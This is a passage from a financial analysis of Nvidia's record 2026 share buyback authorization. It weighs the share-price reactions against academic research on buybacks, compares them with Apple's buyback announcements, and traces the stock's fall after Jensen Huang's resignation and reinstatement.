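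Lucent also lost far more from lost sales than from bad loans. It set aside a few billion dollars to cover loans that customers couldn't repay, but its annual revenue fell by more than $16 billion, from $28.9 billion in fiscal 2000 to $12.3 billion in fiscal 2002. Even customers with good credit had stopped buying, because they already had more network capacity than they could use. A similar pause by the hyperscalers would hurt Nvidia's buyback more than a default in Ohio would.

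## Share prices and research on buybacks: what investors inferred

Nvidia's shares rose by about 2% on 28 September 2026, the day it announced the $150 billion increase. By 4 December they had fallen about 39% from that day's price, after a scandal over Huang's conduct and new doubts about AI spending. A share price reflects everything investors expect of a company, so neither move is a good measure of the cash that AI chips generate.

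### A small rise on 28 September

*NVIDIA Rises 2% as Board Authorizes Record $150B Buyback Increase* (Moadel, 2026) gives a share price of $229.25 during that day's trading. With about 24.1 billion shares outstanding, the 2% rise added roughly $110 billion to Nvidia's market value. At the time, AMD, a rival chip designer, and a fund that holds semiconductor shares were each down 1%. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index was down 0.6%, about 2.6 percentage points behind Nvidia. Nvidia published no results that day, so the buyback is the most likely reason for its rise.

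Chance could also explain the rise. If news about Nvidia alone typically moves its shares by about 2% a day, which is plausible for such a volatile stock, a gap of 2.6 points or more in either direction would occur on about one trading day in five.

The purchases alone can't justify much of a rise in the share price. Holders who keep their shares profit from them only if the company buys below true value, and $150 billion was 2.7% of Nvidia's market value. To make each remaining share worth an extra 2% of its price, Nvidia would have to buy shares worth about 72% more than it paid. Unless the rise was chance, investors probably learned something from the announcement about Nvidia's prospects or its plans for its cash.

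The shares looked cheap relative to expected earnings. KSL reported that they traded at about 16.5 times the profit per share that analysts expected over the next 12 months. That was the lowest multiple since January 2015 and below the 15-year average of 30.

A price of $229 and a multiple of 16.5 imply expected earnings of about $13.90 a share, roughly 40% more than Nvidia would earn in a year at its July-quarter rate. The shares were cheap only if profit kept growing quickly. Some analysts took the low multiple to mean that investors expected profit growth to slow. Memory-chip makers often trade at their lowest multiples near the top of a boom, when investors doubt that the profits will last.

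### Why Apple's larger gains are hard to compare

Apple's shares rose more after its record announcements, but Apple published quarterly results at the same time.

| Announcement | Company's shares | Nasdaq market, same day | Sum as share of market value | Results at the same time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple, May 2018 | +4.4% | −0.4% | 11.7% | Yes |
| Apple, May 2024 | +6.0% | +2.0% | 4.1% | Yes |
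| Nvidia, September 2026 | about +2% | −0.6% | 2.7% | No |

Apple's figures are for the trading day after each announcement, and Nvidia's are intraday. The Nasdaq figures are for the Composite index for Apple and the Nasdaq 100 fund for Nvidia.

In 2018 investors feared that the expensive iPhone X was selling badly, but Apple reported that revenue had grown 16%. In 2024 its revenue fell by less than analysts had expected, and its executives forecast a return to growth. The news in either year could have raised Apple's share price without a buyback.

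Investors had also expected much of the money Apple authorized for buybacks. Apple had authorized $90 billion in each of the three years before 2024, so only about $20 billion of that year's $110 billion was a surprise. Its market value rose by about $160 billion the day after the announcement. In 2018 Maestri had already said that Apple meant to reduce its cash to the level of its debt over time, and investors could guess that it would do so partly through a large buyback.

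Relative to Apple's market value, the 2018 authorization was almost three times as large as the 2024 one, yet Apple's shares beat the Nasdaq by similar amounts, 4.8 percentage points in 2018 and 4.0 in 2024. This suggests that the earnings results mattered more than the size of the buyback, though two days are too few to be sure.

Nvidia's May 2026 announcement had the same problem, because the company added $80 billion to the authorization and raised the dividend on the day it reported its April quarter. Axios' *Nvidia announces a shower of cash* reported that the shares wobbled in after-hours trading. Data center computing revenue was $60.4 billion, slightly below the $60.8 billion analysts expected, which may have offset any enthusiasm about the payouts. The September announcement is therefore the clearest test of the four, although the share price reaction was small enough to be ordinary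 noise.

### Three explanations for large buybacks

Economists have offered several reasons for large stock buybacks, three of which lead to different expectations about what happens next.

One explanation is signalling. Managers know more about their business than outsiders do, and they may buy back shares when they think the market price is too low. If so, the shares should rise when investors hear of the plan, and good news should follow. If investors react too cautiously at first, the shares should also beat the market for some time afterwards. The signal is more believable when the company has to spend money to send it, because managers of a weak company could otherwise copy it. An authorization requires almost no spending until the company starts buying.

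Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that managers may prefer to spend free cash flow on poor projects, because running a larger company brings them more power and often more pay. He used "free cash flow" to mean the cash left after a company has funded every project worth funding, which is narrower than the accounting measure. His main example was the oil industry, which kept exploring heavily after the price rises of the 1970s and bought businesses it knew little about.

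On this view, paying out spare cash raises the share price because shareholders no longer fear that managers will waste it. The rise should be largest at companies with plenty of cash and few good projects. But Jensen thought debt restrained managers more than buybacks or dividends did. Lenders can sue a company that doesn't pay, whereas managers can drop a promised buyback.

Gustavo Grullon and Roni Michaely argued in *The Information Content of Share Repurchase Programs* (2004) that companies buy back more shares as they mature and have fewer good investments. They studied programs announced between 1980 and 1997. Contrary to the signalling explanation, profitability did not improve after the announcements. The companies cut their spending on equipment and research, reduced their cash holdings and became less risky.

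Grullon and Michaely also found that share prices rose more at companies likely to overinvest, which supports Jensen's explanation. The two explanations are compatible, since a mature company with high profits is most likely to have money to waste. They differ from signalling mainly in that a buyback can be good news for shareholders even when the company's growth prospects have declined.

### What event studies can show about one company

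An event study compares the change in a company's share price around an announcement with the change in the wider market, or in the shares of similar companies, over the same days. Averaging over many announcements removes most of the effect of unrelated news.

David Ikenberry, Josef Lakonishok and Theo Vermaelen studied 1,239 US buyback announcements from 1980 to 1990 in *Market Underreaction to Open Market Share Repurchases* (1995). The shares beat the market by an average of 3.5% around the announcement. The largest companies gained only about 2%. Over the next four years, the whole group beat similar companies by an average of 12.1%.

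Almost all of that later gain came from companies whose market value was low relative to the book value of their assets. Those companies beat their peers by 45.3% over the four years, while companies with a high market value relative to book value showed no lasting advantage. This pattern favors the signalling explanation, because managers of unpopular companies are the most likely to find their shares underpriced.

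*Are Buybacks Good for Long-Term Shareholder Value?* (2019), by Alberto Manconi, Urs Peyer and Theo Vermaelen, widened the test to roughly 20,000 announcements made between 1998 and 2010 in the United States and 31 other countries. On average, shares again rose roughly 1% to 2% around the announcement and did better than comparable shares over the following years. The gains were generally larger for shares that were more likely to have been underpriced.

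In a newer study, *The Persistence of Long-Run Abnormal Returns Following Stock Repurchases and Offerings* (2016), Fangjian Fu and Sheng Huang found that the long-run gains after US buybacks had disappeared for programs announced from 2003 to 2012. Investors may have learned of the pattern and bid up prices sooner, or companies may have begun buying back shares for reasons other than a low price.

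Nvidia's 2% rise is close to what Ikenberry and colleagues found for large companies, but the match means little. Suppose news about a single company typically moves its shares by 7% over the five days around an announcement. Averaging across 1,239 such companies reduces the uncertainty to about 0.2% (7 ÷ √1,239), which is small enough to distinguish a 3.5% gain from chance. Nvidia's rise is a single observation with the full 7% uncertainty, so it could easily be chance.

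The problem is worse over longer periods. A company's shares can easily beat or trail the market by 60% over four years for reasons unrelated to buybacks, which would hide a 12% effect. If Nvidia's shares double or halve by 2030, that will not show whether the buyback was a good signal.

Nvidia is also unlike most companies in these samples. Hundreds of analysts and fund managers study it, so its executives probably have less of an advantage over outsiders than those of a small manufacturer in 1985, although they see customers' orders first. Nvidia looked cheap relative to its expected earnings, but its market value was many times its book value. The 1995 study found no long-run gain for such companies.

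### Which explanation fits Nvidia

The size and timing of the increase fit the signaling explanation. Nvidia's board approved a far larger increase than a routine renewal required, when the company's earnings multiple was at its lowest in more than eleven years. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told Reuters that Nvidia was signaling confidence in lasting demand, though the AI buildout wouldn't continue at its current pace forever.

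Nvidia's purchases support this reading less well. If its managers thought the shares were a bargain at $229, they had reason to buy quickly, but Nvidia's weekly spending rose only slightly in the four weeks after the vote. A sincere signal can also omit bad news that the directors don't know. The board opened its investigation of Huang in November, after press reports, and Nvidia has since said that senior managers failed to disclose relationships as its policy required. The directors probably did not know about this serious risk to the company when they voted in September.

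Michael Jensen's explanation fits some of Nvidia's spending. Nvidia was spending heavily on stakes in other companies, and critics already disliked its investments in its own customers. Shareholders who shared those doubts had reason to welcome a larger buyback. But Huang did not offer to buy fewer stakes, and Nvidia is not obliged to finish the purchases. The $25 billion of notes it sold in June also restrains its managers very little, because the interest is tiny compared with its incoming cash.

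The maturity explanation is the one that worries investors in a growth company. Axios reported in May that Wall Street sees large payout increases as a tacit admission that a company is running out of profitable investments. A sudden dividend increase can also suggest that managers are preparing for slower growth.

Huang replied in September that Nvidia generated enough cash to invest and return capital together. Its accounts support this so far. Nvidia spent $4.5 billion on property and equipment in the first half of fiscal 2027, compared with $3.2 billion in all of fiscal 2025. It spent about $16 billion on research, sales and administration in the same half-year, up from less than $10 billion in all of fiscal 2023. It also committed to buying far more components. Nvidia was increasing almost every kind of investment, unlike the companies that Grullon and Michaely studied, which were cutting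 theirs.

The Axios reading is still right in a weaker sense. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it can't spend $127 billion of free cash flow a year on its own business. Hiring enough engineers to spend even half of that would probably be impossible, and Nvidia has bought stakes in other companies partly because it has so much cash left over. A company can have more cash than its business can use and still grow fast. The surplus would be evidence of maturity if research spending, capital spending and component orders began to fall while the buyback continued.

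### Whether Nvidia's valuation could rise as Apple's did

Some investors hoped that larger payouts would lead the market to pay more for each dollar of Nvidia's earnings, a change known as a re-rating. Mark Lipacis, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, wrote in May that Apple's sharply higher payouts in 2016 and 2017 were a good precedent, and that Apple's case "indicates a large capital return program could coincide with re-rating," according to Axios.

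Apple's multiple rose from about 10 or 11 times forward earnings in mid-2016 to more than 20 times by the end of 2019. The rise coincided with buybacks, but the timing doesn't fit well with buybacks as the cause. Apple spent about $133 billion on repurchases in fiscal years 2013 through 2016, and its multiple was still low at the end of that period. It spent $30 billion in fiscal 2016 and $33 billion in fiscal 2017, the years Lipacis named, compared with $45 billion in fiscal 2014. Its spending did not jump until fiscal 2018, after the change in tax law.

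Apple's revenue from apps, subscriptions and other services also grew quickly over those years, which made its income look less dependent on the next iPhone. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway began buying Apple shares in 2016, and shares in most large American companies became more expensive too. Buybacks may have helped by showing that Apple would not waste its cash, but investors had known about them for years.

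Investors would have to believe that Nvidia's customers will keep buying at a high rate after the present buildout for its shares to be re-rated in the same way, and a buyback can't give them much evidence of that. Based on earnings expectations in September, a return to the average multiple of 30 would have put the shares at about $417, whereas retiring 3% of them raises earnings per share by about 3%.

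A quick re-rating would also make the buyback less effective, because $150 billion would buy only about 360 million shares at $417 each, compared with roughly 655 million at $229. Long-term shareholders would benefit most if Nvidia bought at the lower price and the shares rose afterward.

### The shares after Huang's resignation

Nvidia's shares continued to rise after the announcement and reached a record on 6 October, at a price of roughly $250. Then they fell.

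| Date in 2026 | Event | Nvidia's shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 November | Huang resigns | Down more than 14% at first, then down 4.3% at the close, $166.19 |
| 18 November | First trading day after the results | Early gain disappears |
| 19 November | Wider fall in US shares | Down 3.3% |
| 23 November | Board reinstates Huang | Up more than 30% at one point |
| 4 December | Nvidia delays its quarterly filing | Down 7.8%, to about $139 |

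CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* reports that the resignation came during an investigation into Huang's alleged affair with a woman whom US intelligence agencies suspect of spying for China. The Chinese government denies the connection. The shares dropped more than 14% when trading opened on 12 November, then recovered half of that (Tangermann, 2026, *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia*). The closing price in the table comes from AiSeek's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns; shares briefly fall more than 14%* (2026), which cites Chinese media.

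Much of the decline came before that week. AFP reported in *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) that the week's loss was about $800 billion while the shares were down 13% on the day. This implies Nvidia was worth about $4.4 trillion when the week began, about a quarter less than at its October record. Reports about the affair had started some weeks earlier, but neocloud shares had also fallen sharply in October, so investors were probably worried about AI demand as well as Huang.

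Nvidia's results of 17 November beat its own forecast, and the company raised its growth expectations for fiscal 2028. The relief was brief, and the shares were falling by the next day, according to dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS 2* (2026). Semblen's *AI and chip stocks fall before Nvidia earnings* counted 19 November as the sixth losing session in a row. The S&P 500 fell 2% that day, so most of Nvidia's 3.3% loss probably reflected the general decline.

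*Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reported that the board had rejected Huang's offer to return but reversed itself on 23 November, apparently at President Trump's behest. Varghese's article of the same title reported that the shares jumped more than 30%. Nvidia's chip sales that morning were no higher than the day before, yet the decision about one executive moved the price about fifteen times as far as the largest buyback authorization ever had, and far more than a quarter with record sales had.

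The recovery did not last. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, said in CNA's *Wall Street ends mixed; Nvidia weighs on Nasdaq* (2026) that investors had decided to give Huang "a pass, but lawmakers and regulators have not." Two days later Nvidia delayed its quarterly filing. During trading on 4 December, the company was worth $3.30 trillion, or $136.81 a share, according to 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026), and the shares closed slightly higher.

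Some of that day's fall was unrelated to Huang. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI was falling behind its internal revenue targets for the quarter. Several neoclouds also fell, and the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.4%. News about OpenAI is much more directly relevant to Nvidia's future cash flow than news about its chief executive's private life.

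### What the fall changes

The lower price of $139 makes Nvidia's earlier purchases look expensive. It bought about 203 million shares in the first half of fiscal 2027, at an average of about $195. Those shares would have cost about $11 billion less at $139. If Nvidia had waited and spent the same amount at that price, it could have retired about 80 million more shares, or 0.3% of the company. The loss to each remaining holder is small, and it would disappear if the shares proved to be worth more than $195. Nvidia had not yet published the average price it paid in the October quarter, when the shares reached their record.

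At the lower price of $139, the $227.3 billion left in October would buy about 1.6 billion shares, or 6.8% of the company, compared with 4.1% at September's price. The shares would trade at only about 10 times forward earnings, based on analysts' September estimates. If Nvidia's managers thought the shares were cheap in September, they should be keener to buy now.

They may not be free to do so while the investigation continues, except under a trading plan adopted earlier. Nvidia may have to wait until it has disclosed more, and the price may have changed by then. A low price also makes it costlier to pay staff in shares. At $139, Nvidia has to issue about a third more shares to award the same value than at $184, the average value of new awards early in fiscal 2027.

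The fall in Nvidia's share price did not reduce the company's cash. When one investor sells shares to another at a lower price, Nvidia neither pays nor receives anything, and its customers still owe it the same amount. The share price can give some indication of future cash, since it depends on how long investors expect the boom to last, but in November it also depended on who they expected to run the company.

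The scandal could still reduce future cash flow. S&P Global Ratings is considering downgrading Nvidia's credit rating, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). A downgrade would raise Nvidia's borrowing costs and might make its guarantees less useful to its partners. The investigation also covers possible breaches of export rules, which could lead to fines or lost sales.

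Doubts have also arisen about Nvidia's accounts. On 4 December the company disclosed a material weakness in its internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors in its financial reports. It told investors to stop relying on its earlier conclusions about those controls and on the opinion of them given by its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. It did not withdraw its financial statements, and said the weakness had caused no misstatement in them. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told MarketWatch that this appeared to remove the bigger risk (*Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed*, 2026).

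Nvidia also warned that the weakness could lead to a material misstatement that it would not catch in time, and it is still reviewing the accounting for certain shipments in Taiwan. After it last missed a deadline, in 2006, Nvidia restated three years of results because it had recorded the cost of employees' stock options wrongly. An error in that cost changes reported profit but not necessarily cash, because Nvidia pays the cost in shares. An error in accounting for the Taiwan shipments could matter more to the buyback if Nvidia has counted sales that it will have to refund.
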